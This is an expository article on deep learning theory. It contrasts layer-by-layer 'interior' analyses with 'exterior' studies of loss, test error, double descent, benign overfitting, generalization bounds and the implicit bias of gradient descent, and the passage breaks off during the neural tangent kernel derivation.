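# Interior and exterior analyses of deep learning: studying a network's layers, or its loss and test performance

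## Two ways of analysing a trained network

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing a list of numbers through a series of processing steps called layers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines what the layers do by adjusting the network's many numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The trained network usually works on new inputs too, for reasons that theory only partly explains. Researchers look for the rest of the explanation through exterior and interior analyses. Exterior analyses treat the network as one unit and study how many mistakes it makes, how that number changes with size or training, and which of the many possible solutions training arrives at. Interior analyses measure what each layer does to the data. *A Law of Data Separation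 in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023) introduced the two names.

The choice matters because two networks can have almost the same training loss but differ in their layers and test performance. He and Su trained two 20-layer networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They trained the first in the ordinary way, adjusting all the layers together. For the second, they adjusted only the first ten layers while holding the last ten fixed, and then did the reverse. Both networks learned to classify every training image correctly, and their training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, was almost the same: 0.0021 for the ordinary network and 0.0019 for the two-stage one. On new images, the ordinary network was right 23.85% of the time and the two-stage network 19.67%. Both scores are well above the 10% expected from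 guessing but still poor, because the networks had few images to learn from, each shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels in a single colour channel. The classes also separated at a nearly constant rate from layer to layer in the ordinary network, but less regularly in the two-stage one.

One pair of networks four points apart is not enough to establish that the irregular interior caused the worse score. But the training loss was, if anything, lower for the worse network, and although the test score distinguished the two correctly, it does not show where in the 20 layers the difference arose.

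### The parts of a small classifier

In *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, Ho (2022) studied LeNet-5, a small early network for reading handwritten digits, on the MNIST collection of digit images. The input is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers. The first layer slides six small filters over the grid and produces six new grids, which contain 4,704 numbers in total. Later layers squash the values into a fixed range, average neighbouring cells and apply more filters, reducing the list to 400 numbers, then 120, then 84, then ten. These last ten numbers are scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

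The network is a composition of functions, f(x) = f_L(…f₂(f₁(x))…), where x is the input and each f_l is a layer. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. If the squashing and averaging steps count as layers, Ho's network has ten layers, so every image has ten representations, and a user sees only the last.

Before training the weights are random and the scores mean nothing. Training needs a penalty for wrong outputs, and Ho used the common one, cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Averaged over the training images, this penalty is the training loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves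 all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w⁺ = w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples (32 images in this case) instead of the full set, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through all the training images.

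Test error is the share of images outside the training set that the network gets wrong, and the generalization gap is test error minus training error. Ho trained the network once on all 60,000 training images and once on every sixth image, and recorded the following percentages.

| Training images | Epoch | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
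| 60,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 15 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 13.0 | 11.2 | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

After 15 epochs the two networks make equally few mistakes on their own training images, but one makes more than twice as many as the other on new images. These are all exterior measurements, but Ho also took an interior one. For every image at every layer, Ho found the other image with the closest representation and checked whether it showed the same digit. The share of mismatches roughly measures how mixed together the classes are at that layer. This share generally fell from layer to layer, and the early epochs of training lowered it most in the final layers. The convolution and pooling layers near the input, which filter and average, hardly changed throughout training.

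### Depth and training time

He and Su distinguish the two approaches in the closing discussion of their paper. Most of the paper concerns their finding that each layer reduces a measure of class overlap by about the same factor, which they call the law of equi-separation. They present this as a way of treating the network as "a sequence of transformations". They write that existing analyses often consider the exterior instead, "focusing on the loss function or test performance, without considering the intermediate layers". Research on which solution training selects is also mostly exterior, since it usually treats the network as a single function from input to output.

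An interior analysis typically follows the data through the layers of a finished network, from the raw input to the last layer, which He and Su call "non-temporal dynamics". Much exterior work instead tracks how the whole function changes from one training step to the next. The division is not strict, since He and Su also repeated their layer-by-layer measurement at several epochs to see when the pattern appeared.

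Exterior work includes research on the neural tangent kernel, local elasticity and double descent. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a very small training step on one input would change the output for another, and is calculated from the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. Local elasticity measures how much an actual training step on one input changes the prediction for another, relative to the change for the first. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows.

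Local elasticity is their own earlier idea. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, asked how an update on one example affects the rest. If a network takes a training step on a picture of an Egyptian cat, its prediction for a Persian cat should change noticeably. A step on a German shepherd should leave its prediction for a trailer truck almost alone. To put a number on this they defined

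S(x, x′) = |f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|

where the step is on x and the bystander is x′. A network is locally elastic if S is large for similar inputs and shrinks gradually as x′ moves away from x.

On two artificial data sets, He and Su compared S with the distance between points. For networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so influence almost always fell with distance. For linear networks of the same size, they were −0.48 and −0.14. Changing a linear model's output at one point also changes its output at distant points.

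They then tested the idea indirectly on real images. They trained a network to tell one broad class from another, such as mammals from vehicles, recorded S for pairs of mammals during training, and applied a standard clustering method to the resulting table. The method could split the mammals into cats and dogs, although the training labels did not distinguish them. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) gives a version of the measure for any number of classes and cites later work that derives good generalization from local elasticity. The measurement requires only the network's predictions before and after a training step, so there is no need to examine the hidden layers.

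### What each approach can explain

The argument for exterior analysis starts from performance, which is what made deep learning interesting. Classical theory gave no reason to expect networks with more weights than training examples to do well on new data, and an explanation of why they do has to end in a statement about test error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls test loss the most important measurement of any learning system. It adds that although researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, the quantities that obey simple laws are typically aggregates over many weights and samples, just as the pressure of a gas follows a simple law even though the path of each molecule is hopeless to predict.

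Theorists can also prove theorems about coarse quantities. If the network is very wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights, its training becomes equivalent to a well-understood kind of regression with the neural tangent kernel, and theorists can predict its average test error on a given task with good accuracy. But in this limit, which theorists call the lazy regime, the hidden representations barely change. Simon and colleagues concede that such models often overstate how much data real networks need. He and Su go further and write that analyses based on the kernel cannot capture the effect of depth. That is a little too strong as a general claim, because the kernel depends on the architecture, including the number of layers. However, the analysis does not explain how layers come to do different work during training.

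The case for interior analysis rests on the fact that test error measures only the network as a whole. If a 20-layer network has a lower test error than an 8-layer one, we can conclude that depth helped, but not what the additional layers did. Ho makes this criticism of end-to-end accuracy, and applied the nearest-image measurement to two deeper networks trained on 100 classes of photographs. Training and test images differed most in the final layers, which the generalization gap cannot show. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about judging systems by their outputs. Two models that behave the same on every test may compute that behaviour differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

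Interior analysis has no settled measure comparable to counting wrong labels, because there are many reasonable ways to measure how well a given layer separates the classes. Ho expects that the nearest-image error is not necessarily the best choice. The measure used by He and Su is the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them, and they suspect that convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image, may need a different one. A regularity across layers may therefore depend partly on the choice of measure as well as on the network.

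### One theory for both

Simon and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of analysis. Their April 2026 paper proposes a single theory covering the training process, hidden representations, final weights and performance of networks, which it calls "learning mechanics" after statistical and quantum mechanics. They think such a theory is hard to develop because the architecture, data, objective and update rule interact in complex ways, even though all four are known and experiments are easy to run. They expect progress from methods that worked in physics, such as exactly solvable toy cases, limits of infinite size and simple empirical laws.

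They give scientific, practical and safety reasons for the effort. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which then explained far more than engines, and the principles behind artificial networks might likewise help us understand brains. Theory already helps engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and carry them over to a large one. On safety, they argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate.

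The proposal deliberately leaves out a good deal, including the particular mechanisms that a trained network uses, which mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for example by deleting a component and watching what changes. By this standard, interior analysis is the wider category. It includes Ho's measurement at each layer, which describes how the classes separate but doesn't alter anything inside the network.

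Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They think learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability can help each other. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a meaningful feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's representation space, or that a mechanism is located in an identifiable subset of components. A mathematical theory could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how mechanisms form during training. The paper compares this second role to that of evolution in biology. Interpretability research also gives theorists specific phenomena to explain, such as the wave-like features that appear in networks trained on arithmetic. Barez and colleagues likewise treat the study of the learning trajectory as a separate research direction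 from the analysis of a finished model.

*Quick paper review*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that its main practical success, the transfer of settings between model sizes, can also be derived by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer adds that the programme is less ambitious than interpretability because it does not try to recover the algorithm that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this second point, saying that a quantitative theory of this kind will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. The first objection is harder to answer, and their reply is more a forecast than a rebuttal. They say that partial theories of small pieces of deep learning are already useful and that a full account of large language models will take considerable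 time.

### Cases on the boundary

Some results do not fit neatly on either side. Implicit bias is the preference of a training method for some solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. Often the preference concerns the output function, as when theorists show that training drives certain networks towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. But it can also concern the layers. Take a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another, W₁ up to W_L, with no nonlinearity between them. Simon and colleagues review the result that, when the training steps are vanishingly small, the quantity

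W_l W_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}

keeps its initial value throughout training, for every pair of neighbouring layers. If all the weights start close to zero, the difference starts close to zero as well, and neighbouring layers have to grow together. This is a statement about the interior, and theorists reach it from the training rule alone, without passing any data through the layers.

The last hidden layer is also hard to classify, because its representations are internal but only one step from the output. Late in training, the representations of each class tend to cluster around a single point, and these points form a symmetric arrangement. This is called neural collapse. He and Su treat such findings as facts about the network's "surface" and use "interior" only for what lies beneath it. Simon and colleagues classify neural collapse, the steady separation across layers and the conserved quantity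 described above together as coarse properties of representations and weights.

Local elasticity also connects the exterior and interior analyses. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes models of training that assume local elasticity, a property of how predictions influence one another, and produce neural collapse, a geometric pattern in the last layer. He and Su traced local elasticity to the inside of a two-layer network. For a linear network, the ratio of the two prediction changes is (x·x′ + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1). For a ReLU network with random weights, the ratio is approximately this expression multiplied by the fraction of the hidden neurons active for x that are also active for x′. A cat and a truck have few active neurons in common, so a training step on one has little effect on the prediction for the other.

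## Explaining test error without looking at the layers

Exterior analysis can start from statistical learning theory, which is older than deep learning. The theory explains test error using the set of all functions a model could compute under some setting of its parameters (its weights and other trainable numbers). If the set is small and there are many training examples, any function in the set is unlikely to fit the examples by luck. A low training error then implies a low test error, whichever function training produces. For a finite set of |H| functions and n examples, the gap between the two errors is, with high probability, at most on the order of √(log |H| / n). Most models can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists replace |H| with a measure of flexibility. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest group of inputs that the model can label in every possible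 way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the set can match random labels, on average.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for neural networks, bounds from the VC dimension grow at least as fast as the number of parameters. When parameters outnumber examples, these bounds are often vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing. They could still have been useful if training reached only a small and simple enough part of what a network could compute.

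### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, largely removed this hope. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so that the images carried no information about the labels, and trained standard networks on the result. The accuracies below, in percent, are from runs without explicit regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

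| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose towards the 90% expected from guessing as the randomized share grew.

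Inception's generalization gap is about 14 points with the true labels and about 90 with random labels. Any bound on the gap that depends only on which functions a network can reach has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than about 90 points. Rademacher complexity is near its maximum here because it measures the ability to match random labels. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained model can change when one example changes. Its definition ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases either. Explicit regularization helped only a little. A weight penalty and randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%.

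None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a model needs a simple set of functions to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. Without that guarantee, it may still do well on particular data. The experiment showed that the classical guarantee could not explain why these networks did well.

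### Double descent

Classical theory predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) proposed the double descent curve, in which test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. To produce this curve, an experimenter trains increasingly large models on the same training set and plots the test error of each. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly.

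In a regression with one output, the threshold is where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. A classifier must match one output per class for each example, so *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) puts the classifier's threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of classes.

The reason for the peak is easiest to see in linear regression, for which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve. Each of n examples has p features, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. In the simplest case the features are independent and all have variance 1. Let "signal" be the sum of the squared true coefficients, "noise" the variance of the label noise, and g = p/n. When p is larger than n, infinitely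 many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm, i.e. the smallest sum of squares. (Gradient descent from zero ends at the same solution, an example of implicit bias.) The excess error is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise. For large n and p it approaches

noise × g/(1 − g), for g < 1

signal × (1 − 1/g) + noise/(g − 1), for g > 1

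With a signal of 4 and noise of 1, the formulas give these values:

| g = p/n | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error | Sum of squared fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

At g = 0.5 there are two examples for every coefficient, and much of the noise averages out. Near g = 1, very little of it does. The model can only just fit every noisy label, and doing so takes large coefficients that match the labels on the training inputs but give wrong predictions elsewhere. The last column shows how large they are compared with the true coefficients, whose squares sum to only 4. Past the threshold, the model can fit the same labels with smaller coefficients spread over more features, so the noise adds less to the test error. But n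 examples give information about only n of the p directions in which the true coefficients might point, so the model misses the rest of the signal.

This example shows the peak but no gain from extra parameters. The lowest error beyond the threshold is 3, at g = 2, which is three times the error at g = 0.5. As g grows further, the error rises towards 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Between g = 0.8 and g = 1.33, the fitted model has a higher error than that model.

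The second descent can go lower than the first only if the additional features add new information about the label. Hastie and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, the label depends partly on features outside the model. Adding features reduces what the model leaves out, so the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold, although the error eventually rises again. In the other, a few hidden variables determine the label, and the features are noisy measurements of them. Each new feature adds information about those variables. In natural settings of this second case, the error keeps falling beyond the threshold and is lowest when p is far larger than n, as also happens in neural networks.

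The peak also depends on leaving out regularization. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, beats the minimum-norm method at every value of g in the equal-variance case if the penalty is well chosen. When the model lacks some relevant features, ridge regression does best at around g = 1, where the minimum-norm method's error peaks.

Theorists have exact results of this kind for linear regression, kernel methods and models with random features, but networks are harder to analyse. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) argues that the easily analysed linear models do not show the full phenomenon, and that explaining the spike in test error requires separating several sources of randomness in training. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) still called a complete theoretical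 account elusive.

### Where label noise can hide

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model that fits every training label has zero training error but a test error of at least 10% on new data with the same noise. The gap between the two errors therefore cannot shrink to zero, however many examples there are, and a bound on the gap will not explain good performance. The test error may still come close to 10%, the lowest any model could achieve, and researchers call this benign overfitting.

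Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it happens for the minimum-norm solution. The answer depends on the spectrum of the data: the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the principal directions, from largest to smallest. They define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after removing the k largest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

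R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both are rough counts of the remaining directions, and if m directions remain with equal variance, both equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constants, the excess error due to label noise is then

noise × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The term k*/n is the error from estimating the coefficients of the k* strong directions from n examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting noise in the weak directions, and it is small if there are many more weak directions than examples. To match a wrong label, the model adds a tiny amount along each of many weak directions. A new input's values along these directions are nearly unrelated to those of the training inputs, so the additions mostly cancel in its prediction. The model must also preserve the true signal, which requires r₀ to be small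 compared with n.

For example, with 10,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001, r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million. The ratios r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} are then 0.002, 0.001 and 0.01, so overfitting does little harm. In the equal-variance example, by contrast, r₀ = p. When there are many more features than examples, the noise becomes harmless there too, but the signal is also lost, as in the last row of the table for linear regression.

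The condition can be very restrictive. If the data have infinitely many dimensions and λ_k is proportional to 1/(k^α log^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Many more spectra meet the condition if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to solutions that minimize other norms. When that norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

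### Wilson's case for older tools

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these effects need no new theory. They can be explained by a model that can represent almost anything but has a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson's standard example is a high-order polynomial whose penalty increases with the order of each term. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line because higher-order terms are penalized more heavily, but it can still fit pure noise. Wilson also repeats the experiment with partly randomized labels using a Gaussian process, a classical method with a built-in preference for smooth functions. It fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the share of wrong labels rises.

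The formal part of the argument uses a bound that dates back decades. Before seeing the data, give every function h in a countable set a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The bound depends on the weight P(h) of the function h that training found, not on the size of the set. Wilson gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, so log 1/P(h) is at most about 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits, plus a small correction. To use the bound, a researcher trains a network, measures its training error, compresses the model file and puts the compressed size into the formula.

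The bound depends heavily on how far the network can be compressed. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square root for a network stored as 1.65 million 32-bit numbers is about 19, or 1,900%. If the file could shrink to 1,000 bytes, the square root would be about 24%. Networks trained on true labels compress well, and Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 test error for a model with millions of parameters. A network that has memorized random labels cannot be compressed nearly as far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits, enough to push the bound above 100%. Unlike the VC dimension, this bound therefore distinguishes the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels in the random-label experiment.

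Wilson explains double descent in the same way. Past the threshold, all the models fit the training data about equally well, but the larger ones are more compressible after training. As Wilson says, it is still an open question why larger networks have this stronger bias toward simplicity.

Most newer bounds are PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error over a distribution of functions. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an error bound of 9.38% on the MNIST digits for a network with 390,410 parameters. A comparison bound gives 287.7%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The new bound is an improvement, but it is still about nine times the measured test error of 1.02%, so it doesn't explain why the error is that low.

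Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole set of functions to a small gap between training and test error, whatever the data. The new accounts rely on the simplicity of the single function that training selects, but a function with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. They accept that the compression bounds are valid and can be informative, but the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights. Calling this assumption about the data Occam's razor does not justify it.

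The two positions are closer than they sound. Wilson also says that real-world data tend to have short descriptions, and that networks work broadly because they share this tendency. The bound then proves that a particular compressible network will do well on new data from the same source, but it doesn't explain why photographs of cats and trucks allow such a network to exist. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers without endorsing any, including that the world itself is simple and that people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns.

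### Limits on what a bound can know

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that error bounds must fail in some cases if they use only the training set, the trained model and the set of functions it came from. Suppose a model could label a collection of inputs in any way, and it is trained to fit half of them. If the true labels of the other half match the model's predictions, its error is zero. If those labels are random, so that it gets half of them wrong, its overall error is 1/4. The training set and the model are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based only on this information must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

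Knowing the training algorithm helps in bounding test error, but Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on every source of data. They note that a bound may still be tight for a given network and data set, and that some researchers may not care about tightness everywhere. They advise stating which data or algorithms a bound is meant for. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask for something similar when researchers appeal to simplicity.

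Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, found a similar obstacle in linear regression. In one of their data sources, new inputs never coincide with training inputs, and the memorized noise does almost no harm. In another, test inputs often repeat training inputs, and the model returns the noisy labels it memorized. The fitted models give no clue as to which source they came from. A bound based only on the model, the sample size and the confidence level has to allow for the bad source, so it sometimes stays above a fixed constant while the true excess error goes to zero. (They also assume that the bound does not get much worse with more data.)

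This does not rule out the classical method altogether. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies it only to functions that fit the data exactly and have a limited norm, and recovers benign overfitting in linear regression. Its bound uses the covariance of the data, which Bartlett and Long's bounds do not use. For deep networks, however, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and, in some tests, negatively correlated with generalization, so that tighter bounds went with networks that generalized worse.

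### What a model without layers leaves out

Linear regression has no hidden layers, but it also shows the peak in test error, the second descent and benign overfitting, so we cannot learn what depth adds from these curves. Hastie and colleagues point out that the features in their models are fixed in advance, whereas a network learns its features together with its prediction rule, and that this difference could change the results significantly.

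Wilson agrees that learned representations are largely what sets neural networks apart. For example, two faces turned at nearly the same angle can have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate that angle can give them similar representations in its deeper layers. An account that starts from a fixed measure of similarity does not explain how the network learned a better measure.

The random-label experiment has the same limitation. Without regularization, all four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly, and they had similar numbers of parameters, yet Inception classified 86% of new images correctly and the network with one hidden layer only 51%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for small norms does not explain why some architectures do better than others. A compression bound might reflect the difference if the better network compresses further,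 but it would not identify the computation responsible.

A network trained on random labels predicts no better than chance, just like an untrained one. But *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such networks still learn properties of the images. Starting from one of these networks could help when training on new images with real labels, but under other conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

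Researchers who favour exterior analysis see the generality of these results as a strength. Simon and colleagues cite behaviour shared across many systems as some of their main evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible, because it shows which phenomena need a common explanation. They also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees for the worst case. The formula of Hastie and colleagues does this by predicting the error at each value of g rather than only giving an upper bound. If the peak appears in models without layers, there is little reason to look to depth for its basic cause. This reasoning works well for the peak, but it is less help in explaining the large lead that deep convolutional networks took over other methods on ImageNet, because that lead is a difference between models rather than something they share.

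## Which solution training selects

When a network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and some of them do badly on new data. The random-label experiment implies that such bad settings exist, because a network that can fit almost any labels could fit 10,000 correctly labelled photographs together with 10,000 wrongly labelled ones. With the correct half as its training set, this network would have zero training error but misclassify every photograph in the other half. Ordinary training on the correct half alone rarely produces such a network, and much of exterior theory is an attempt to explain this by implicit bias.

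### Weights that never stop growing

Take the smallest possible classifier, with one weight w and one training example, whose input is 1 and whose label is +1. Let the penalty be the exponential loss, exp(−w), which behaves much like cross-entropy once the example is on the right side. No finite weight brings this loss to zero, so training always pushes w upwards. If the steps are infinitesimally small, a simplification called gradient flow, then

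dw/dt = exp(−w)

Multiplying both sides by exp(w) shows that exp(w) grows by 1 per unit of time. Starting from w = 0, this gives

w = log(1 + t)

and the loss is 1/(1 + t). The weight reaches 4.6 at about t = 100 and takes until t = 10,000 to double to 9.2.

With one weight, there is nothing to select, since every positive w gives the same answer. Now suppose there are two weights and two examples, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), both labelled +1. The score of an input is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and any two positive weights classify both examples correctly. Doubling both weights doesn't change how any input is classified, so only their ratio matters. The same calculation as before gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

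| Time t | Training loss | w₂/w₁ | Distance from the boundary to the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The boundary is the line where the score is zero, and the distance in the last column is the margin. At the start w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁, because the example at (0, 2) has the larger input and therefore the larger gradient. That example's loss then shrinks quickly, and the other example's gradient becomes the larger one. In the limit the boundary is equally far from both examples, which gives the largest margin possible for a line through the origin, even though the loss function has no margin term.

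Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens for every data set that a linear model can separate. If the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and the learning rate is small enough, the weights behave as

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is the maximum-margin separator, the same solution that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, finds by solving for it directly. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, because the loss on all the others is exponentially smaller. The weights end up as a combination of these nearest examples. The starting point and the step size make no difference to the final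 direction.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. For almost every data set, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why continuing to train can help even after the training error reaches zero. They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which their theorem does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the average loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

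### From linear models to networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each layer) has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. As in the linear case, scaling up the weights doesn't change the network's decisions, so the margin has to be normalized by dividing the smallest correct-side score on the training set by the L-th power of the weight vector's length.

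Lyu and Li's proof assumes an exponential-type loss and a network that already classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and it approaches the normalized margin itself as training continues. The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, but it covers smooth networks under ordinary gradient descent too. In practice the margin grows slowly, because the gradients become tiny. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, they drove the loss on MNIST below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin grew much faster. The trained networks also became noticeably harder to fool with small changes to the image.

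Unlike a linear model, a network is not guaranteed to reach the largest possible margin. Lyu and Li show that the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem. Every well-behaved maximum satisfies these conditions, but points that are not maxima can satisfy them too. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for networks that are only nearly homogeneous. These include networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The result requires the training loss to first fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from exact homogeneity.

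The evidence that deep networks generalize because training gives them large margins is weak. Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020), in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks*, point out that a deep network has many margin maximizers, that training can reach different ones from different starting points, and that they will generally differ in test performance. Which of them is best is an open problem. Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, report that empirical studies have found little evidence that norms and margins correlate well with generalization. They also studied networks trained with the squared loss, which can do as well as cross-entropy on classification. These networks can reach zero loss with either small or large margins. In their model, without a penalty on the weights, training finds a large margin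 only if the weights start close to zero.

### The lazy limit and the reply to it

The margin theorems describe where training ends after unlimited time. The neural tangent kernel describes the whole course of training, for a simplified network. Call the network's output f(x; w) and its random starting weights w₀. If the weights move only slightly, the output stays close to its linear approximation,

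f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient keeps its starting value here, so every input has a fixed list of features, one for each weight, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. This is linear regression, although the features are complicated functions of the input. The kernel compares two inputs through these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

Suppose we train with half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and let e be the list of errors on the n training examples. Under gradient flow,

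de/dt = −Ke

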